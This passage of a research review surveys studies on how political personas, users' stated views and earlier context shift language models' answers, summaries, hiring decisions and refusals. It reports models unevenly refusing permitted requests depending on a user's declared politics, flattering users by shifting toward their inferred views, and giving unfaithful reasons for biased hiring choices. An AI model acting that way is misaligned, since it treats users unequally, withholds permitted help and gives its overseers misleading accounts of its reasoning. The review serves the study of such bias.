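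### Party identities and political statements

A party label has much larger effects when the questions are political. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate its agreement with twelve value statements, six typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They asked about each statement 100 times in new sessions, with no identity or with an instruction to be a Republican or a Democrat.

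| Mean agreement | No identity | Republican identity | Democratic identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican statements | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic statements | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

The Republican identity moved GPT-4o's answers much further than the Democratic one, but the model started close to the Democratic end and had little room to move further that way. With the Democratic identity, its answers to the Democratic statements rose by 0.41 out of a possible 0.57 (72%), and its answers to the Republican statements moved about 69% of the possible distance. With the Republican identity, its answers moved only 54% and 55% of the possible distance on the two sets of statements. By this measure, GPT-4o adopted the Democratic identity more completely.

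The model was mostly just following the instruction. But the instruction described only one belief, that government should provide fewer services, while the statements also covered abortion, marijuana and adoption by same-sex couples, so the model filled in the party's other positions itself. Instructions with only the party label or only the belief about government produced the same pattern, but with much smaller changes. A user who states one political view may therefore lead a model to assume several others, at least when the later questions are political.

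Dong and colleagues suggest correcting a model's left-leaning default by assigning it the disfavoured identity. The averages under the Republican identity, 0.90 and −0.54, are closer to the middle, but the individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale six points wide. An average near zero can come from strong agreement with some statements and strong disagreement with others, rather than from neutral answers.

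*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models judged political messages when given neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning personas. With a neutral persona, the models generally avoided strongly endorsing messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made their endorsements much more polarised. With the left-leaning persona, models endorsed messages that used persuasion techniques less than messages that didn't, but this difference almost disappeared with the right-leaning persona.

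That asymmetry is more interesting than the polarisation, which is expected from partisan personas. Wariness of manipulative language is useful in a model that checks political advertising, but here it depended on the persona's political side. However, the models' answers showed how far they endorsed a message, not whether they detected manipulation, so a right-leaning persona might have recognised a loaded phrase and endorsed the message anyway.

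### Political personas in everyday writing

A political persona may have little visible effect once the subject changes. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models then filled in questionnaires, wrote personal stories and social media posts, and answered questions on subjects such as musical taste. GPT-4o labelled the traits expressed in the open-ended answers, and its labels agreed reasonably well with a manual check of 100 examples (kappa 0.68).

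The researchers measured consistency with *entropy*, which describes how evenly the answers divide between the possible labels:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of answers with label x, and n is the number of labels. The entropy is 0 if every answer has the same label and 1 if the answers are split evenly among the labels. With two labels, a split of 92 to 8 gives about 0.40. Answers with no clear label count as random, so entropy also rises when a persona doesn't show in the answers.

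The happy and sad personas expressed their own trait with an average entropy of 0.00 to 0.26, depending on the model. Political personas expressed theirs less consistently, with an average entropy of 0.36 to 0.70. Reusens and colleagues attribute much of this inconsistency to questions that gave the models little opportunity to express a political view. For example, libertarian personas often discussed their favourite music without mentioning taxes.

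This is mild evidence against spillover into unrelated conversation, but it doesn't show whether a political stance would change the score given to the accountant's résumé. GPT-4o checked for recognisable signs of politics, and a résumé score can be five points too low without showing any such signs.

The study also reports spillover between traits, which is hard to interpret without a run that has no persona. Llama-3.3-70B expressed a consistent level of happiness under political personas (entropy 0.15) and an even more consistent level under occupational ones (0.05). The model may express happiness by default, whatever its persona, and the researchers name model defaults as one cause of the pattern, along with stereotypes.

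### Political cues without a persona

People often judge an argument by whether their own party makes it, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether political cues have the same effect on models without a persona. They gave ten models the materials from four earlier experiments involving 8,558 people in total. The texts described policies such as an energy law or oil drilling, and varied which parties supported them, how polarised the issue was, or whether readers would have to justify their opinions.

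In the experiment on the energy law, people who expected to have to explain their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The models didn't reproduce such patterns. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by how much support people gave, then did the same for each model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Only three of the 22 comparisons with enough data were significantly positive, and the highest tau was 0.53.

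Some of the models reacted to political cues, but not in the way people do. Unlike a person asked to justify a party affiliation, who usually has one, a model without a persona has no party for the cue to activate. Still, in the experiment on the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when the text mentioned justifying one's party affiliation, but not in the other conditions. In another experiment, most of the models gave identical arguments noticeably different strength ratings when only the surrounding political information changed. An argument's quality doesn't depend on who endorses it, so this is close to spillover on the same issue, though the changes didn't follow the human pattern.

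Refusals limit the evidence, because only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in the analysis of all four experiments. Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas in one experiment, and these didn't produce the human pattern either. They contrast this with earlier work, including a study of legal summaries, in which personas did produce something like motivated reasoning.

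### Requested and unrequested slant in summaries

A summary can be slanted without containing a false statement. Whether the user asked for the slant matters when testing for spillover. Some of the test prompts in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) are instructions to write from a patriotic perspective or to "Challenge the mainstream Western narrative". A distorted account written in response to these prompts may be harmful, but the user requested it.

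Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied both the slant GPT-4o has by default and the slant it shows when asked to take a political perspective. They had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and of the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's account or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the model wrote as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave it political opinions drawn from survey data and had it adopt the perspective those opinions reflected. All the versions were factually accurate.

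Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. The differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's d of 0.14 for the default version, 0.28 for the liberal one and −0.13 for the conservative one.

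The researchers requested one of these slants and the other is the model's default, so neither is spillover. The historian role is unlikely to have caused the default slant, because GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events also tended to be liberal without it.

Which framing seems stronger depends on the baseline. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal framing moved readers by 0.21 and the conservative one by 0.11, so the liberal framing seems about twice as strong. Compared with GPT-4o's default, the liberal framing moved them by only 0.10 and the conservative one by 0.21. The second comparison is the relevant one for spillover. But these figures measure the effect on readers, which depends on how persuasive a text is as well as how slanted. The conservative version, for example, had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

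### Legal summaries written for one side

Legal roles are a better test of unrequested slant because some of them carry a duty to be balanced. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal and half in private law. Each model summarised every ruling in several roles and with no role. The researchers told the models to include arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of the other side when acting as a defence attorney, and to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts when acting as a prosecutor, as Swiss law requires.

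In a preliminary test, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compared o1's summaries with summaries by legal experts. It scored each of o1's summaries for bias from 0 (none) to 10 (high), based on what the summary left out. The judge's summaries averaged 6.48. The defence attorney's averaged 0.48 higher and the prosecutor's 0.15 higher, while those of the two sides' attorneys in private cases averaged 0.50 and 0.57 higher.

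The prosecutor's slant, which went against the instruction, was about 0.15, less than a third of the defence attorney's, which was requested. The standard deviation within a case, after accounting for role, was 0.73 (variance 0.536). Measured in standard deviations, the defence attorney's effect was about 0.65 and the prosecutor's about 0.2, which is small by the usual convention.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the scale measures slant crudely. A judge told to be impartial scored 6.48, which suggests that o3-mini penalised omissions of every kind. To measure direction, Cho and colleagues also listed the facts in each ruling and labelled each as favourable or unfavourable to one side. A summary's slant is the share of favourable facts it includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. A summary with 8 of 10 favourable facts and 5 of 10 unfavourable ones scores 0.3, while one that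 omits half of each scores 0. The researchers found that summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt included instructions to be balanced.

The researchers expect a similar effect when a model infers the user's role from earlier conversation, and they call this *stakeholder drift bias*. If a lawyer has spent an hour preparing a defence with the model and then asks for a neutral summary of another ruling, the model might still select facts for the defence. That would be the same kind of spillover as in the résumé example. But this remains a prediction, because the experiment stated every role explicitly in the task prompt.

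Researchers can sometimes trace a slant to a particular piece of text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a pro-life slant in contextual claims generated by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers removed guidelines from the model's instructions one at a time. Only one guideline significantly increased the slant, and without it neither of their two measures of bias was statistically significant. This identifies the text responsible, but it can't show whether the guideline was meant to favour one side of the abortion debate, in which case the slant was requested, or had some other purpose, in which case the slant leaked.

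### Hiring experiments vary the applicant

Many studies cover hiring, but nearly all of them test whether a model treats applicants differently because of who they are. A test of spillover would vary the political text that comes before the résumé.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with small cultural markers, such as the ability to speak Tamil. Each model chose between a résumé with the marker and an otherwise equivalent one without it, then chose again with the order reversed. A fair model should choose each version half the time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions to test whether models respond to real differences in qualifications and whether they respond to indirect signs of an applicant's background. Testing the response to qualifications would also be useful in a study of political stances, because it would give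 the effect of a stance something to be compared with. A three-point shift in an applicant's score, for example, would matter more if removing a required qualification lowered the score by only five points.

Two other studies change the description of the evaluator. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has the model assess freelancers as a recruiter, and varies the characteristics of the recruiter, the freelancer and the project. A researcher could easily add the recruiter's politics to this design. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) tells its model that it is a leading expert with 25 years of experience in evaluating résumés, on the grounds that a persona can influence a model's criteria. Some proposed hiring systems therefore already use personas, although this persona has no political content.

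### Race and gender gaps that appear with realistic context

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on how surrounding text affects hiring decisions. Earlier studies had found that simply instructing a model not to discriminate removed racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts, then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used real résumés from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns.

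The gaps returned, even though every prompt still included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompt described Meta's culture, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

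The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed all the phrases in Meta's description that praise diversity and so could lead a model to favour underrepresented groups. They also found similar gaps with text from General Motors and Palantir. The effect of a piece of context is therefore hard to predict from its apparent meaning. Even if a left-wing essay changed hiring decisions, the change might not favour the applicants we would expect from reading the essay.

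Asking for a short explanation before the decision removed the racial gap in the setting with Meta's description, but the gap came back when the researchers added the instruction to be highly selective. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. For one résumé, it gave reasons that each seemed plausible alone. It accepted the résumé under the name Tamika Williams because the applicant's skills from government work would transfer to a technology company, and rejected it under the name Todd Baker partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

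This is only suggestive evidence about political spillover. The added text described a company and the job, so it was relevant to the task, unlike an essay on immigration. The researchers measured differences between groups of applicants, while a political stance might lower everyone's score equally or affect only applicants with some connection to politics. All four instructions against bias mentioned political orientation, but the experiment didn't vary the politics of the applicants or the evaluator. The experiment does show that text around a résumé can change who gets an interview, and that a fair result with a short prompt may not hold with a longer one.

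The company description also changed how much an applicant's race mattered. If a political stance did the same, an audit would need to compare groups of applicants as well as overall scores.

### Editing the model's activations

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks intervened inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, much as one direction on a map corresponds to north. Karvonen and Marks used a method called *affine concept editing* to find the directions for race and gender and set every activation to a neutral position along them.

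The researchers first ran the model on artificial examples that differed in race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, scaled the difference by how much each number normally varies, and shrank the result to length 1. This gave the direction u. They then measured how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b. For a single attribute, the edit changes an activation v into

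v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 5, so that b is 3. An activation at 4.2 is 1.2 above the midpoint, and the edit subtracts 1.2 along u to bring it to 3. An activation at 1.5 also ends up at 3. Later layers can then no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart, while the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text, for race and gender together.

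In the four open models the researchers tested, the gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college affiliation, such as Howard or Georgetown, signaled race, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. This makes it less likely that the edit only removed the effect of particular names.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. With the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, overall interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

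Overall interview rates changed more with the realistic prompts. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral Small 24B's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. The researchers interpret these changes mainly as bias correction, but that explanation seems incomplete for Gemma. If two groups of equal size have interview rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher adds only 6 points to the average. Gemma's rise of 13.5 points suggests that the edit also made the model more lenient in general, which is a threshold shift. An employer using the method would need to check how many people the model accepts as well as whether it treats the groups equally.

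The edit also requires access to a model's activations, which companies using GPT-4o or Claude through an online service don't have. Karvonen and Marks didn't try it on political stances. That would require finding a direction in the activations that represents the stance in the earlier text, which may be harder to isolate than an applicant's race or gender.

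## Experiments with political material earlier in the conversation

Other experiments include political material in the conversation without assigning the model a persona. For example, researchers give the model a partisan book or tell it how the user votes, then ask it questions.

### Reading partisan books

Geng and colleagues put their 51 survey questions to six models before and after each model read a political text. They used seven conservative and seven progressive texts, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders, and cut each off at 80,000 words. The prompt asked the model to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the document, without asking for an opinion or mentioning the survey. Each question offered a choice between supporting and opposing a policy, such as rent control or the death penalty.

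On average, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, GPT-5 changed 13.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed 6.7%. The GPT-5 figure may be a mistake, since the results for individual texts in the paper's appendix average only 10.4%.

The answers shifted towards the politics of the text, and conservative texts changed more answers than progressive texts did. The table averages the appendix results for each side and includes a test in which the models took actions instead of answering questions.

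| Model | Survey answers changed (conservative / progressive texts) | Tool choices changed (conservative / progressive texts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% / 5.6% | 11.8% / 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% / 9.3% | 22.5% / 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% / 10.6% | 30.0% / 25.7% |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% / 20.2% | 48.1% / 16.9% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the models' initial answers, which were mostly progressive, so conservative texts had more answers to change. The models also rated their agreement with each policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted movement away from the initial side as positive. On this measure, Grok 4 moved an average of 37 points after conservative texts and almost none after progressive ones. Progressive texts may still have had an effect, because a move to the left counts as positive where Grok started on the right and as negative where it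 started on the left, so the two can cancel out in the average.

The choice of text made a large difference. GPT-5 changed 31.4% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, a detailed policy programme for a conservative US government, but only 2.0%, or one answer in 51, after reading Burke.

For the tool choices, the researchers turned survey topics into small tasks. In one, the model approves or denies entry applications at a border checkpoint. In the paper's example, the model turned away a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. This part of the experiment most resembles scoring a résumé, because the model decides about a person without being asked for its views. But a border officer of any politics might turn away a traveller without documents, so some of the choices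 classified as political may not reflect a political stance.

### How much of the change is random

A model can change an answer between two runs even if it reads nothing in between, so the share of changed answers always includes some random changes. The paper reports no run that repeated the survey without any reading, and none with a neutral text of the same length. Its significance test can't rule out random changes either, because it only tests whether the average share of changed answers is above zero, which would also be true of a model that answered at random.

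Another part of the experiment gives a rough upper limit on how many answers changed at random. The models researched the same 14 texts on the web and summarised what they found, which put much less of the original writing into the context. GPT-5 then changed 1.7% of its answers on average, and none for five of the texts. Grok 4 changed 10.8%. Random changes would also occur here, so they probably account for less than half of Grok's 27.2% and very little of GPT-5's change after *Mandate for Leadership*. The comparison can't rule out the possibility that reading 80,000 words of anything makes answers less stable, which would require a test with a neutral book.

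The tool-choice results look less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its choices after each of the 14 texts, whichever side the text was on, as we would expect if it often decides differently on a second try. Grok's tool choices do seem to follow the text, because they changed almost three times as often after conservative texts as after progressive ones. The headline rate of change for Grok's tool choices, 23.3%, is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the rates for individual texts average 32.5%.

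### Removing the most relevant sentences

If a book changes a model's answer on gun control because it contains an argument about gun control, the effect should stay close to the subjects the book covers. The effect could extend to subjects the book never mentions if its general political tone is responsible. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to find the sentences in the book closest to each survey topic. In one version they replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a redaction mark, and in another they kept only those sentences.

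Removing the sentences did not reliably shrink the effect. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after conservative texts, however many sentences were removed. The researchers conclude that the shift comes from the text's overall framing and not from specific information about the topic.

I would expect the same result if the books were simply repetitive, and the other version of the test points that way.

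Keeping only the relevant sentences also changed 77% to 90% of Grok's answers, so those sentences were enough to change answers, even if they weren't necessary. Two hundred sentences are perhaps a twentieth of an 80,000-word text. The reading prompt also gave the title, so even without the passage on guns, a model might still have identified the text as *The Conservative Mind*.

The test was small, with two models, six texts and ten topics. Each rate is based on 30 answers (three texts from one side, ten topics each), so one answer changes it by 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1's share of changed answers after conservative texts fell from about 17% with ten sentences missing to 7% with 200 missing, a difference of only three answers. Grok's rates are far above its 34% on the full survey, so the chosen topics or texts must have been unusually effective. The test doesn't show whether a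 partisan text affects judgments on subjects it doesn't discuss.

### Political questions with answers already filled in

A prompt can also convey a stance through a series of answers. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art. Before each one, they placed other political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers already filled in. These earlier questions covered nine subjects, including vaccines, guns and the death penalty.

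In the researchers' first drafts, every left-wing answer was "yes", so a model could have copied the word without following the politics. They therefore wrote an opposite version of each example and mixed the two versions at random. For instance, a person who answers "yes" when asked whether abortion should remain legal at any stage would answer "no" when asked whether the law should restrict it after the first trimester.

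Answered examples had more effect than system prompts. Telling models in the system prompt to take a left or right position, or listing positions on the nine subjects there, had little effect on most models. With four answered examples in the user's message, the gap between the left and right conditions became substantial, mostly on economic questions. The gap grew steadily as the researchers went from one example to nine. A stance in an earlier turn may therefore not always be weaker than one in a system prompt. An essay the model wrote itself is closer to a set of answered examples than to a left or right label.

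In the next test, Bianchi and colleagues inverted the 200 questions, so that a "yes" counted against freedom. Most of the models then shifted even more, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only Gemma 2, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano still moved as expected. The researchers suspect that models recognise this kind of questionnaire from their training data, or that training makes them more guarded when a question directly probes for a liberal position.

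A simpler possibility is that left-wing examples make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. This would look like a political shift on the original questions and a shift to the opposite side on the inverted ones. It would be a threshold shift, like the one that made a small Llama model flag more posts regardless of the target. This explanation doesn't account for the larger shifts on the inverted questions, but it fits the last experiment, which mixed both versions so that a general tendency to say "yes" would cancel out. GPT-5 mini and nano still adapted clearly in all six languages tested, but most of the other models moved little, and Llama-3.3-70B hardly moved at all in English.

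Two features of the design limit the evidence it provides about spillover. The researchers compared left with right and had no neutral condition, so they can't tell which side shifted the model's answers. They also presented the political answers as examples of how to respond, and a model may reasonably treat examples as instructions. A series of earlier answers can influence the next one even when none of them are political.

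### Paragraphs about presidents and household objects

D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, used something close to a neutral control. They placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each proposition of the Political Compass Test and had the model respond in its own words. Six of the articles were about US presidents, six about kinds of music and six about household objects such as a cup or a sink. They combined ten phrasings of the question with four additions that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 compass scores per paragraph.

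The main results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model modified to stop it refusing. The paragraph about Donald Trump moved the model 5.25 points to the right on the 20-point economic axis, and the one about Barack Obama moved it 1.58 points to the left. A paragraph about a table also moved it 1.19 points to the right, and the average shift across the six objects was 0.90 points.

If a paragraph on any subject moves this model about 0.9 points to the right, the effect of a president's politics is the difference between the model's score after a paragraph about that president and its score after a paragraph about an object.

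| Paragraph about | Economic shift compared with no paragraph | Economic shift compared with the average object |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +4.35 |
| George W. Bush | +2.39 | +1.49 |
| George H. W. Bush | +1.96 | +1.06 |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | −0.97 |
| Joe Biden | −1.30 | −2.20 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −2.48 |

An experiment that used no paragraph as its baseline would have ranked the effects in the wrong order. Against that baseline, the George W. Bush paragraph has a larger effect than the Obama paragraph, and the Clinton paragraph has none. When the baseline is the object paragraphs instead, Obama's effect is larger than Bush's, and the Clinton paragraph moves the model one point to the left.

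The responses suggest that a text can work like a persona when the model starts to speak as the text's subject. After the paragraph about Trump, the model sometimes spoke as Trump, and one response began "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)", though nobody had asked it to play either role. A larger model is less likely to speak as an object, and even in the other small model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, paragraphs about objects had little effect. Political paragraphs, however, had the largest effect in every model tested.

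### The user's wording and declared politics

Users reveal their politics in the words they choose. *Framing the Narrative* tested whether such wording affects models' answers, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

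Within these averages, reversal rates varied widely by answer format, AI judge and model. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of pairs when they chose from fixed options and in 9.8% when they wrote freely, though the free-text figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of the fixed-option pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The gap between open and closed models therefore partly reflects the difference between GPT-6 Luna and the other two closed models.

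Random flips explain only some of this. The researchers ran every prompt five times, and in the fixed-option format most models rarely gave contradictory answers between runs. The answers also moved in a consistent direction, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale in the open-weight models. When the question contained a political premise, such as the pressure that immigration puts on public services, the gap between opposing versions was 1.22 points.

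*Framing the Narrative* tested how models use facts about the user by putting a short biography before an ordinary survey question. The biographies used 2,700 profiles that combined ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. In the open-weight models, it accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in answers after allowing for the other traits, none of which accounted for more than 2%. Those models' answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points, compared with 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The paper leaves Gemini out of this comparison because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts, with more failures for conservative users than for liberal ones.

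Stating a party affiliation can also change how a model describes the facts. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) gives the example of a user who opens with "I am a Republican" and asks about healthcare as an election issue. The model's answer focused on the party's opposition to the Affordable Care Act, while another version of the prompt produced a list of disputes, including public insurance for all and drug prices. Neither answer is false, but they would give readers different ideas of what the debate is about.

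### A user's identity and a user's opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models a short news item on a policy dispute, such as stricter air-quality standards, and asked for a comment. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Others included a first-person argument for one side without indicating the user's identity. A third set included both.

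Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers calculated each model's range as the difference between its furthest shift to the right and its furthest shift to the left. When given only the user's identity, Kimi K2.5 had a range of 15.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B a range of 4.6. When given only the user's opinion, Llama had a range of 10.3, while Kimi moved slightly against the user, with a score of −5.2. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to opinion had a rank correlation of −0.76, so the models that reacted most to who the user was tended to react least to what the user argued.

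Kimi would therefore appear resistant in a spillover test that used only stated opinions. The result also suggests that some models infer a whole set of views from a label. When a user from a strongly conservative group argued for a left-wing position, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right, following the group's usual views rather than the user's stated one.

Together, an identity and an opinion had an effect well below the sum of their separate effects and close to the larger of the two. A user who has already revealed a party affiliation may therefore have little further effect on the model's judgments by arguing for that party at length.

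A user's identity also left fewer visible signs than an opinion did. The judges found that comments omitted one side's facts 9% of the time when the prompt had no information about the user, 20% when it had an identity, and 28% when it had an opinion. Fu and colleagues warn that a shift caused by identity is harder to notice, but their prompt contributed to this by telling the models not to mention the user's social category. It also said that the analysis was for a user with the stated background, which a model could take as a request to tailor the comment. The judges' ratings are also rough, correlating with human ratings at 0.63 on a sample of 100 comments that followed both an identity and an opinion.

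### Conversations with several turns

All the tests of the user's politics so far used a single exchange. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate a chatbot for at least ten minutes, in an experiment with 266 participants and 50 controversial topics. The chatbot started on the opposite side. People hardly changed their minds, but the chatbot moved towards their positions, and moved further when it had their personal details. Shifts in stance were most likely after someone told a personal story.

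The result is hard to interpret because the chatbot had to start by arguing against its opponent. From there it could move mainly toward the opponent's view, so a return to its default view would also look like agreement. The debate also stayed on one topic, so the experiment tested persuasion more than spillover into unrelated judgments.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) comes much closer to the question. The experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The simulated user revealed a position through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In the conversations about abortion, the user also asked about gun control, which had not come up before. A baseline group of simulated users asked their questions without revealing anything about themselves.

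Only Grok applied the politics the user had expressed on abortion when the topic changed to gun control. The other systems correctly guessed the user's general ideology when prompted, so a model can infer a user's politics without acting on them when the issue changes. This is the best evidence that a stance early in a conversation doesn't always affect what comes later.

Timoneda's results are weaker evidence about how a system would judge a résumé. Some of the systems mostly avoided taking sides on abortion. Gemma refused everyone, and Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. A system that declines to give an opinion has little opportunity to shift it, but the same system will readily score an accountant's résumé. Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and every system went along with the user's taste. The restraint seems to apply to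 subjects that the systems treat as politically sensitive, and a résumé doesn't appear to be one.

### Tasks outside politics

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) reports a rare test of whether a user's declared politics affect how a model handles a non-political task. A simulated user introduced themselves to GPT-3.5 in a few sentences and then made a request that the model sometimes refuses. Some requests were political, such as asking for a defence of nationalising major industries. Others asked for information that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as how people cheat on tests.

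The model refused political requests much more often when they conflicted with the user's declared politics. It refused right-wing requests from 76% of liberal users and 44% of conservative ones, and left-wing requests from 68% of conservative users and 40% of liberal ones. For requests for restricted information, refusal rates did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives (p = 0.18).

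The equal totals don't rule out an effect of politics, because the two groups were refused on different requests. A model could be stricter with liberals on one request and with conservatives on another, yet refuse both groups equally often overall. The statistical test for such differences was highly significant. But each side had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT, and refusals of requests for restricted information also varied between sets of biographies that described the same ethnic group. The differences may therefore come from other details in the biographies rather than politics.

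Li and colleagues found that the model refused requests for restricted information from fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, 5% more often than from fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. Across the league, the more conservative a team's supporters were, the more the model's refusals resembled those for declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). That measure combined political and non-political requests, so it doesn't show that a fan's presumed politics affected the non-political ones. The study also included only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which makes any effect easier to detect than it would be in ordinary use.

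Other facts about a user, such as age, can change a model's answers to non-political questions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models recommended lower starting salaries to older users than to younger users with the same role and qualifications, and were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms. Political affiliation might have a similar effect, but the experiment varied demographic traits instead.

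Nearly all the other experiments test only the answer to a second political question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* went a little further by saving a user's politics to ChatGPT's memory and then asking, in a separate chat, for three scientific developments from March 2025. Many different lists would be acceptable, so a difference between a Republican's list and a Democrat's would be hard to call an error. Scoring a résumé or solving an arithmetic problem would be a better test. Such tasks give the model less reason to use the user's politics, which should make the effect smaller, but they also fall outside the subjects on which developers train their models to be careful.

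## Experiments with earlier material that is not political

A model's judgment can also shift after earlier text that has nothing to do with politics. In some experiments on this, the model judges a separate item after several earlier turns, a sequence that most political studies lack. These experiments show how much change to expect from earlier text in general, which provides a baseline for judging a political effect, but they can't show what a political stance does.

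### Verdicts on code, comments and meals

Companies often have a model judge many items in one conversation because that costs less than starting a new one for each. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts in a conversation change the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions in three areas: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each area had 21 test items, with seven meant to be clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

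The models judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts on other items from the same area. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote them so that every verdict was correct, with bad code rejected and good code approved. Each model judged each item ten times per condition, for about 84,000 answers in total. No user expressed an opinion in these conversations, so the models had no user opinion to agree with.

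In 15.3% of the comparisons, a model's most common answer with a history differed from its most common answer without one. The share was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Temkit estimates that about 1,500 verdicts would change in a service that judges 10,000 items. This estimate is probably too high for most services, because many of the test items were chosen to be borderline.

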